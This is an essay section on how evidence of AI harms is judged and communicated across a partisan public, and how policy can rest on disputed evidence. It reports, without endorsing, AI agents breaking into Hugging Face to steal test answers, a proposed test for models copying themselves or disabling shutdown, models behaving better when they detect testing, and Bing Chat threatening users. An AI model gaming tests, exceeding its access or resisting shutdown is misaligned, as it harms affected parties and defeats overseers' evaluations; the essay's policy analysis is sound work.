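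Asking people to estimate the research group's reliability in advance could make them more careful than usual. If loyalty still affected their judgments, the effect would probably be at least as strong outside the experiment. If it didn't, the researchers should repeat the test without the request for an estimate before concluding that people read such evidence fairly.

After the main test, the researchers would reveal that the first report was invented and show everyone the three real trials in random order. Participants would rate how much each trial should count toward a decision about American schools. Some would have been told earlier that their own party wants limits, and others that the other party does. If the first group gives more weight to the university trial and the second gives more weight to the Sierra Leone trial, participants are probably choosing their objections to suit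 their side. This test is weaker than the first because the news item might also have changed participants' beliefs about tutors.

The researchers could recruit an additional sample of teachers to separate material interest from loyalty. A teacher who fears losing work to AI tutors has a reason to welcome a report of harm, but that reason doesn't depend on which party wants limits. If the news item affects teachers and other participants equally, loyalty is the better explanation.

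Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read. *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI* (Duan, Ma’rof and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week study of 132 Chinese undergraduates in which structured courses made attitudes toward AI less extreme, while independent research made them more extreme. The sample was small and came from one university, and the study didn't examine group identity. Still, people who judge a given report fairly may grow further apart in their views because they look for different reports.

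The tone of the debate could matter too. The experiments in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* suggest another version of the test, in which the same report on AI tutors appears during an angry exchange between the parties. If loyalty affected people's judgment only in that version, the way politicians argue about AI would be a larger part of the problem than the public's existing opinions.

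## Communicating harm evidence to a divided public

People who have to report that an AI system caused harm can't wait for the missing experiment before deciding who delivers the finding, which harms to stress, what kind of evidence to lead with and which remedy, if any, to propose. The main general advice from research on cultural cognition is what Kahan calls two-channel communication. The first channel is the information itself, which should be accurate and easy to follow. The second is what the information seems to mean for the listener's group, which should let people accept the finding without feeling disloyal.

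### One climate study with three introductions

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested the advice on about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. Everyone read the same article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so the planned limits on emissions wouldn't prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts. Participants then rated how convincing the study was, whether its authors were biased and whether policymakers should rely on it yet.

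Before reading the article, each participant read one of three randomly chosen news stories. In the first, a society of geophysicists responded to the study by calling for stricter limits on emissions. The pictures showed smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner. In the second, the same society called for investment in geoengineering, and the drawings showed machines that remove carbon from the air or whiten clouds. The third story was about who should pay for traffic lights near new buildings.

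Readers had equal reason to trust the study in the first two stories, since independent scientists relied on it in both. But hierarchical individualists rated it 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.16. The two groups' ratings were therefore closer when the proposed remedy was a new technology.

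The groups were about as far apart after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights, so the geoengineering story didn't reduce the existing division. It only avoided the extra division that the emissions story produced, which was clear only among the Americans. The gap between the two groups' levels of worry about climate change also didn't differ significantly between the stories.

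About half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians thinking less of the study. Kahan and colleagues count this as success, because they want groups to weigh evidence with equally open minds, whatever they conclude. But someone who thinks the study is sound might not want to lose part of the audience that accepted it. Hearing about a technological fix didn't seem to make people complacent. Readers of the geoengineering story worried slightly more about climate change than readers of the traffic-light story.

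### Who delivers the message

In the HPV vaccine experiment, when two experts argued against the positions their values suggested, readers were hardly more divided than people who had read nothing. This is a reason to look for unexpected messengers, and there are plenty on AI. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed the same declaration on AI policy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it too. The declaration's priorities included keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable.

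Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested how unexpected messengers affect hostility between the parties. They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each talk with a chatbot about a political issue of their choice. The chatbot played a supporter of either party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Before the conversation, participants felt an average of 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other.

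The researchers compared each group with people who talked to a like-minded member of their own party. The difference in warmth was 5.3 points smaller among people who talked to an opponent who agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among those who talked to an ally who disagreed. Both groups also came to see the parties as closer on the issue. But participants' own opinions didn't change, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later.

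A Republican who calls for AI safety rules might therefore make Democrats think better of Republicans for a while. Republicans who oppose such rules would be like the participants whose ally disagreed with them. Those participants felt cooler toward their own party but kept their opinion. The experiment measured feelings about people and parties, and its results are no reason to expect that either side would judge evidence of harm differently.

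A messenger can lose influence by seeming to belong to the other party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants who received no warning moved an average of 1.20 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted against their party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. They moved an average of 0.86 points, so the warning cut the persuasive effect by 28 percent, with a plausible range of 16 to 40 percent.

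A more neutral warning, that AI systems in general can be biased, made no detectable difference. People seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was on the other side. Warned participants also wrote and argued more, which fits motivated reasoning, though people might also argue more with a source they have good reason to distrust. ChatGPT was still persuasive, and 22 percent of the warned group reversed their opinion, compared with 34 percent of those who saw no warning.

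The warning used only authentic photographs and true facts about Altman's donations and public statements. If the leaders of a research group that reports AI harm have donated mostly to one party, opponents may therefore be able to make its findings less persuasive without saying anything false. The experiment concerned a chatbot and economics, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for human researchers reporting on AI.

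### Which harms to stress

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared messages about six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. They wrote three messages on each and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. From each set, people picked the message they found most compelling and the one they found least compelling. The simplest way to score a message in such a test is:

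score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each person answered 15 of these questions, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or next to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

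These scores are only relative, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive, or if none was. The test recorded which messages people preferred, so it can't show whether a message changed anyone's beliefs or led anyone to contact a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and have trouble relating to dangers nobody has experienced. That may be right, but respondents could also have picked extinction as least compelling because they thought it was unlikely.

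Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the test, had a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to find ways to mobilize the public behind rules on AI. The ranking may still be right, but they chose the wording of all 18 messages, and a better message about extinction might have ranked higher.

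*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked American voters about statements from prominent people instead of writing its own messages. One of the two most popular statements described AI as working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and in favour of a rich elite. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI is perhaps the best thing civilization has created, and 31 percent disagreed. Agreement with a statement can reflect what people already thought about elites, so it is weak evidence that the statement would persuade them of anything about AI.

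There is little evidence that communicators need different moral arguments for liberals and conservatives. Castelo and Ward found that arguments based on conservative values did no better among conservatives than arguments based on liberal ones.

### A warning or an incident

The research firm Engagious compared two ways of making catastrophic risk believable. It held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July 2026 script used warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that these warnings were "fairly convincing to liberals" but did not convince conservatives.

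For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the story with a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that the whole script works with men and women of both ideologies. It doesn't report the story's effect separately for liberals and conservatives.

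It makes sense that an incident would persuade people whom a warning didn't, because a warning depends on trusting the person who gives it. A listener may suspect that executives exaggerate the power of their products. Someone who distrusts Altman can still accept that a break-in happened, especially when the company admits it. The break-in makes the idea of an AI catastrophe harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it doesn't prove that AI will cause one.

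The focus groups can't establish that the incident caused the change, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In the second version, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Public knowledge of the incident also grew between the two rounds. The people in the August groups may have been more receptive to begin with, and focus group members influence one another.

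Engagious doesn't give the size of the groups. If each ideological group had 20 participants and 60 percent of them found a script convincing, the margin of error would be about 21 points even in a random sample. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of these conditions would take about 392 people in each. Testing whether that difference is 0.2 standard deviations larger for liberals than for conservatives would take about four times as many people in total.

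Engagious doesn't name a client either. A reader would want to know who paid, since the firm was refining a script that argued for safety rules and judged that the opposing, optimistic script was full of weak arguments.

### Whether to say that experts agree

Communicators can also report how many experts hold a view. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues call people's estimate of scientific agreement a "gateway belief". They argue that telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet raises their estimate of the consensus, which makes them more likely to accept that humans are responsible, to worry and to support action. In a 2015 experiment with about 1,100 Americans, this message raised estimates by about 13 percentage points.

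Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that people who saw the consensus message hardly differed from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that the original analysis, which modelled how the attitudes were linked, hid the absence of a direct effect. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their theory predicts an indirect effect through perceived consensus. Kahan also pointed out that campaigners had publicized the consensus for years while Americans remained divided.

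In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message improved people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It changed their beliefs about climate change much less, by between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations. Its effect on worry was about 0.05, which could be due to chance, and it didn't directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

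The consensus message was more effective among right-leaning people and those who trusted climate scientists less, partly because their initial estimates of the consensus were lower. This counts against the fear that stating a consensus would drive the two sides further apart. Kahan was right, though, that knowing what scientists think does little to change people's own beliefs. The largest effect on beliefs was only about a fifth of the effect on the perceived consensus.

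For AI, the first difficulty is finding a consensus to report. Experts disagree too much about catastrophic risk for anything like the 97 percent message to be true. They probably agree more on narrower claims, for example that current training doesn't reliably prevent agents from misbehaving. A communicator who makes a divided field sound united is easy to refute, because critics can quote well-known dissenters.

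### Which remedy to attach

The geoengineering experiment suggests that people judge a finding partly by the remedy that comes with it. If so, ending a report on a rogue AI agent with a call for a large new regulator could lead conservative readers to reject findings they would otherwise have accepted.

Engagious found some support for this among conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" in general but were more open to specific measures. The script proposed six: federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a way to shut AI down in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most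 of them wanted a binding international agreement.

Researchers who publish evidence of AI harms may do better to describe several remedies that appeal to people with different values, such as mandatory testing and investment in defensive technology, than to leave out recommendations. As Kahan and colleagues point out, people outside an experiment hear about a danger while they are already arguing about what to do. If researchers don't mention a remedy, politicians and journalists will supply one. Researchers could test this approach by attaching different remedies to the same report of an AI incident.

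### Exaggerating the harm or the division

Exaggeration can make later evidence less persuasive. In the earlier example, Sam thought a campaign group would probably report harm whatever it found, so its study of AI tutors raised Sam's estimate from 20 percent to only about 22, instead of 43. If people catch a group exaggerating, every reader has good reason to discount its next report in the same way, even if that report is true.

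People also compare claims with their own experience. The claim that AI makes people dumber did badly in the focus groups because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. They were just as unimpressed by the promises about health, food and economic growth in the optimistic script.

The Hugging Face incident is easy to exaggerate by leaving out why it happened. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI's models broke in to steal the answers to a test they were taking. That is alarming enough, since it was the first publicly known attack that AI agents planned and carried out on their own. But someone who hears only that AI escaped and attacked a company may imagine a rebellion, then feel misled when they learn about the test.

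Telling people that the issue has become partisan can also do harm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The headline is accurate, but a conservative could take it to mean that worrying about AI is something liberals do. YouGov could have written, just as accurately, that more than four in ten conservatives have the same worry.

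How divided the public appears depends on the survey question as well as the headline. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI "relatively nonpartisan" in July, after 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats rated it at least somewhat risky for society. Such a broad category can hide differences in how worried people are. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, put the shared concern in the headline and then reported that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, so readers learn about the partisan gap without it being the main news.

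There is no direct evidence that headlines of this kind divide people over AI. The Zika and chatbot experiments suggest that they could, since in both, a short political cue changed how people responded to information. Pollsters still have to report partisan gaps, and hiding one would also mislead people.

### Three strategies for AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates disagree about how to respond as politicians take sides. Some want to stay out of party politics except when necessary, such as when lobbying for AI laws, and to keep quiet about unrelated issues such as immigration or housing. They argue that climate campaigners lost conservatives despite appealing to universal concerns such as children's future. They think this happened partly because industry fought the remedies and partly because campaigners took up other left-wing causes. The chatbot experiment supports their caution,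 since a messenger who seems to favour one party is less persuasive to the other.

But advocates can't keep AI out of party politics by staying out themselves. In September, *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reported that neither party had yet claimed the issue. By November, AI-focused political committees had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). WGAU's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that a Democratic group had also begun working by then on how to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election.

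A second strategy is to make separate cases to the left and the right. The AI industry already does something similar. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, has one organisation for Democratic candidates and another for Republican ones. Safety advocates have worked with conservatives such as Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon who helped found Humans First. Engagious concluded from the focus groups that a single script worked with both sides, which suggests that the messengers may need to differ more than the arguments.

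This strategy can backfire if people think someone has disguised the source of the message. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article, calls Humans First part of a "fake grassroots movement" to infiltrate the right. It claims that effective altruists founded the group and says the group's website doesn't mention them. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. Whether or not the accusation is fair, conservatives who believe it will think a message tailored to them comes from the other side.

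The third strategy is to accept that one party will lead. In the post *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), an adviser to the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the danger will also reduce AI companies' profits, and concludes that advocates should treat AI safety as a fight against corporate power and learn from the populist left. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that a partisan who takes up a popular cause looks better for it without making the cause look worse. Because garrison also supports funding right-wing groups, this isn't an argument for giving up on Republicans.

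YouGov's figures partly support garrison. The gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of worry stayed the same. But after three years of rapid progress and a widely reported break-in, conservatives might have become more worried too if the issue had seemed less left-wing. In the Zika experiment, linking the virus to global warming made hierarchical individualists less worried and did not make egalitarian communitarians more worried.

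In the midterms, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, caution that it is unclear how much AI affected the results for Congress. Democrats did well in general, and campaign groups can choose opponents who are already likely to lose.

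An alliance with one party may also change what advocates ask for. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety concerns as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, where environmental and labour groups have more members and bigger lobbies. It criticizes a moratorium bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and not discussing how to reach an international treaty.

The evidence favours different strategies for different groups. People who test AI models or investigate incidents have the most to lose from seeming partisan, because their findings are useful only if both sides trust them. Campaigners have more to gain from working with a party that wants the same laws. But the same donors often fund both groups, and the public may not distinguish between them.

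### Whether tailoring evidence is honest

Every communicator selects facts, and it isn't deceptive to talk to parents about chatbots and to retired soldiers about weapons, as long as both accounts are true and neither gives a false impression of how likely the harm is. A useful test is whether the communicator would be comfortable with each audience seeing what the other was told. Telling liberals that catastrophe is likely and conservatives that it is a remote possibility would fail this test.

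Some of the advice from Trippenbach and colleagues comes close to misleading people. They recommend vivid stories of harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so such a story can make these deaths seem more common than they are. A campaign that relies on this effect persuades people by giving them a false belief. Communicators can still tell the story, but they should add how often such deaths happen, or admit that nobody knows.

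Trippenbach and colleagues also want to use concern about jobs and children to build support for measures against larger risks. This can be honest if the communicators believe the nearer harms are real and say what the proposed law is meant to prevent. It would be deceptive to present a law to parents as child protection when its main purpose is to stop the development of more powerful models. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, so they may feel used if they discover the law's main purpose later.

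The same applies to remedies. Kahan and colleagues assume only that scientists will and should investigate geoengineering. They don't recommend it just because it appeals to people who dislike limits on emissions. An AI researcher should mention defensive technology to win over readers who dislike regulation only if the researcher thinks it might work.

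## Making policy when the evidence is disputed by group

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The bill set off an argument about how much proof a government needs before it regulates AI, which is harder to settle when people judge the proof by what their group already believes.

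### Whether to wait for proof

While Newsom was still considering the bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that scientists understood AI's risks poorly and that a law passed without a better understanding could do more harm than good. They wanted "highly committal" policies, a term they didn't define, to meet a "high evidentiary standard". They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also favoured more transparency and an early-warning system for dangerous models.

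*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a government that insists on proof before acting may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than other harms, and many of these researchers work for technology companies or receive funding from them.

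A record without disasters can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They quote a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a scientist opposing climate action in 1990 and members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess who said what. The quotations are hard to tell apart, which is a good reason to ask who gains from a delay. But someone doubting a false alarm would use the same words, so the resemblance can't show that the evidence about AI is strong enough to justify regulation.

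Their main proposal is to start with process regulation, which governs how developers work, before substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. For food, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

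A simple formula shows why cheap rules need less proof. Suppose a rule costs *C* and would prevent an amount of harm *B* if a danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the rule is worth having when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *B*

A licensing rule that costs 20 units and would prevent 80 units of harm is worth having if the danger is more than 25 percent likely to be real. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm, by letting the government act sooner, is worth having if that probability is more than 5 percent.

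Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the dangers AI may pose to society. This judgment is hasty, because sceptics dispute how likely those dangers are. Opponents may also fear that the reports will be used to argue for stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. That answer should satisfy anyone who expects lawmakers to read the reports fairly, but it will not reassure a Republican who expects Democrats to treat every incident as grounds for a ban.

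The two camps have since moved closer together. By 2025 the group that wrote the 2024 letter was also warning that industries had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. It recommended that governments make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers from legal action.

### Asking for more proof from the other side

People can set different standards of proof for honest reasons. Someone who thinks a licence would slow medical research will require a higher probability of danger before supporting it. Group loyalty is a more likely explanation when the same person demands more proof for one conclusion than for its opposite.

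A legislator might insist on randomized trials before limiting AI tutors, but buy them for every school after reading a company's case study. Another might want to ban the tutors because of one child's bad experience, but demand ten years of trials before letting a clinic use AI. Legislators can easily shift their standards like this because fields disagree about what counts as evidence. Health agencies look mainly for trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical models, and AI policy has no settled convention.

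Politicians have already cited a lack of evidence to question different AI harms. Casper and colleagues quote the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren and others, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Jacob Helberg, who, discussing the Trump administration's priorities, saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Both may have been right about the evidence at the time. But according to Transformer, many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 and doubted that AI could be catastrophic. If the public notices this, "evidence-based" could become a sign of which side a person is on.

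### Finding out what kind of disagreement it is

Before commissioning more research, a policymaker should find out whether research could settle the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, distinguish five kinds of premise on which people can differ. An argument about whether AI agents should need a licence to act unsupervised on the internet could involve all of them:

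- **Current facts.** How many break-ins have agents carried out? Incident reports can answer this.
- **Forecasts.** Will agents be able to break into a bank by 2028? Forecasters can commit to probabilities now, and others can check them later.
- **Causes.** Do agents break in because of how companies train them, or because companies confine them badly? Experiments can help.
- **Definitions.** Does a break-in during a safety test count as an escape? Lawmakers can write a definition into the bill.
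- **Values.** How long a delay to useful products is it worth accepting to prevent one break-in? This calls for bargaining or a vote.

Koçak and colleagues applied the scheme to almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them about AI. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results into 1,943 conclusions. The models then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. A disagreement counted as a root if it didn't depend on any other. The table gives each kind's percentage of the root disagreements, except for definitions, which make up the small remainder.

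| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| Forecasts | 26 | 48 | 11 |
| Current facts | 19 | 8 | 7 |
| Values | 11 | 7 | 33 |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that modifies itself, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

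The corpus is narrow. It comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and contains only 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about relationships. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer more than 40 percent of the value premises. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover how the disagreements were sorted. The arguments people make in public may also not be what convinced them.

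According to cultural cognition, values shape what people believe about causes and consequences, so a conflict of values would often look like a disagreement about how the world works. Theories based on cultural values would therefore probably have predicted a lot of disagreement about causes and forecasts, although Koçak and colleagues think they would not have. Classifying a dispute can help a policymaker identify which evidence would be relevant, but people may still refuse to accept that evidence. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements about forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity.

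### Agreeing on a threshold before the results arrive

One way to prevent double standards is to decide what a result will mean before anyone knows what it is. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that matches possible discoveries, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Legislators who disagree about how likely a discovery is could still agree on how to respond to it.

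Suppose Congress can't agree on whether advanced AI agents need a licence. Both parties might accept the following rule:

- An independent laboratory runs each new model 50 times in a sealed copy of a company's network, with the developer's usual safeguards switched on. The model gets an ordinary office task, and nobody tells it to escape.
- If the model copies itself to another machine or disables its own shutdown in five or more runs, the developer needs a licence to release it.
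- If no model reaches five within three years, the testing requirement expires.

The expiry date matters because it gives people who are worried about AI something to lose as well.

A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of runs would reach five out of 50 only about 0.3 percent of the time. One that misbehaves in 20 percent of runs would do so about 98 percent of the time. If these were the only two possibilities, the news that a model had misbehaved in five or more runs would have a likelihood ratio of about 300 in favour of the more dangerous one. A legislator who had given that possibility a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, should then move to:

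1/99 × 300 ≈ 3, or about 75 percent

The test is less decisive for models with intermediate rates of misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in 10 percent of runs would reach the threshold only 57 percent of the time, so legislators who care about that range should fund more runs. Choosing the threshold also requires a value judgment. A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of runs would probably pass, but would misbehave about 20,000 times in a million similar tasks.

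The wording needs as much care as the number. After the Hugging Face break-in, people argued about whether to blame the agents or the company, and requiring the usual safeguards to be on would settle part of that argument in advance.

Agreeing on a test and its threshold in advance can expose a double standard, because a politician who accepted the test and then rejects its result will have to explain what was wrong with it. The agreement cannot stop a later Congress from repealing the law. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because developers might train their models to pass the test, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

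### Having opponents design the tests together

People are more likely to accept a test if they helped to design it. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree plan a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one from 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were experts concerned about AI and eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

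They hardly converged. Among the concerned experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate. Among the sceptics, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Dividing one group's odds by the other's shows how far apart they were:

- at the start: (1/3) ÷ (1/999) = 333
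- at the end: (1/4) ÷ (0.0012/0.9988) ≈ 208

At the start, a sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the concerned group's median. One of the best questions identified that would be settled by 2030 could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100 (88 and 90 percent). They put the chance of AI doing severe damage to humanity within a thousand years at 40 and 30 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by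 about 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

Both groups would have found it highly informative to learn whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect group loyalty, with people waiting for their group's permission, but it is also sensible to take notice when well-informed colleagues change their minds.

The study was small and took place before most of the recent progress in AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it, helped choose the concerned experts. Other adversarial collaborations have had more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent found the question too complicated for a yes or no answer. One reason may be that scholars in these projects usually run a study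 together, as Bowes and colleagues did on political bias, whereas the AI participants debated an event that might be decades away.

Opponents probably won't agree on the chance of extinction, but they could agree on a test like the one with 50 runs. A legislature should therefore ask them to settle on such a test and each publish a prediction of the result. The sceptics in the 2023 study distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, so a test might influence them more than further debate.

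### Keeping evidence out of party politics

A test is of little use if half the public distrusts whoever runs it. Under Joe Biden, the US government set up the AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, Casper and colleagues thought the institute might close. It stayed open, but later that year the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

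The new name may have made the American institute easier for Republicans to support. But removing the word "safety" could suggest that safety is a Democratic concern. People may also suspect that an agency whose name changes with the president changes its findings too. Researchers could test this by showing people the same finding under the old name or the new one and comparing how much Democrats and Republicans trust it.

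Public health boards handled the hepatitis B vaccine with little public attention, which suggests that dull routine protects an agency better than a clever name. An AI testing agency could examine every model above a certain size on a fixed schedule and publish its methods before its results. Nobody could then accuse it of choosing a moment or a company to suit one party. Giving both parties seats on its board might also build trust, but it would risk paralysis. The Federal Election Commission, which has six members and needs four votes to act, has often deadlocked along party lines.

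Financial ties can also damage trust. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 letter's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers were entitled to know about those ties, even though they don't make the letter's argument wrong. Readers are equally entitled to know when a foundation worried about AI has paid for a study of AI risks.

Mandatory incident reporting would regularly give an agency evidence that companies hadn't selected. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that admits a failure may look worse than a rival that hides one, and lawyers often warn companies not to put dangers in writing. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that only the European Union required incident reporting. Brazil had proposed it, while Canada, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States had no such requirement.

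A reporting law has to specify who must report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. It should also require companies to disclose how many tasks their agents carried out. Suppose Company A reports 40 incidents in 2 million tasks, and Company B reports 100 incidents in 20 million. Company B has more incidents but a much lower rate, one in 200,000 tasks compared with Company A's one in 50,000.

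### Whether governments should defer to experts

Even good evidence doesn't settle how much weight a government should give to public fears that experts don't share. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that people often overestimate vivid dangers such as tornadoes and underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. He wanted experts who are insulated from politics to make decisions by comparing costs with benefits. On this view, a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their mistakes about risk.

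Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected that many of these fears express values, so experts who dismiss them also dismiss a view of what a good society is. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited rationality, partly because people pick up beliefs from others. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing people's perceptions on that ground. But they conceded that a democracy needn't respect every such belief, however mistaken.

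Sunstein's approach is hard to apply when experts disagree. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still put the risk at 20 and 0.12 percent. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth 167 times as much by the first estimate as by the second, so the choice of experts could decide the policy. Kahan and Slovic add that experts have cultural values too. Cost-benefit analysis also puts a price on risk, often by looking at how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Some people refuse to put a price on a public good, and analysts usually exclude their answers.

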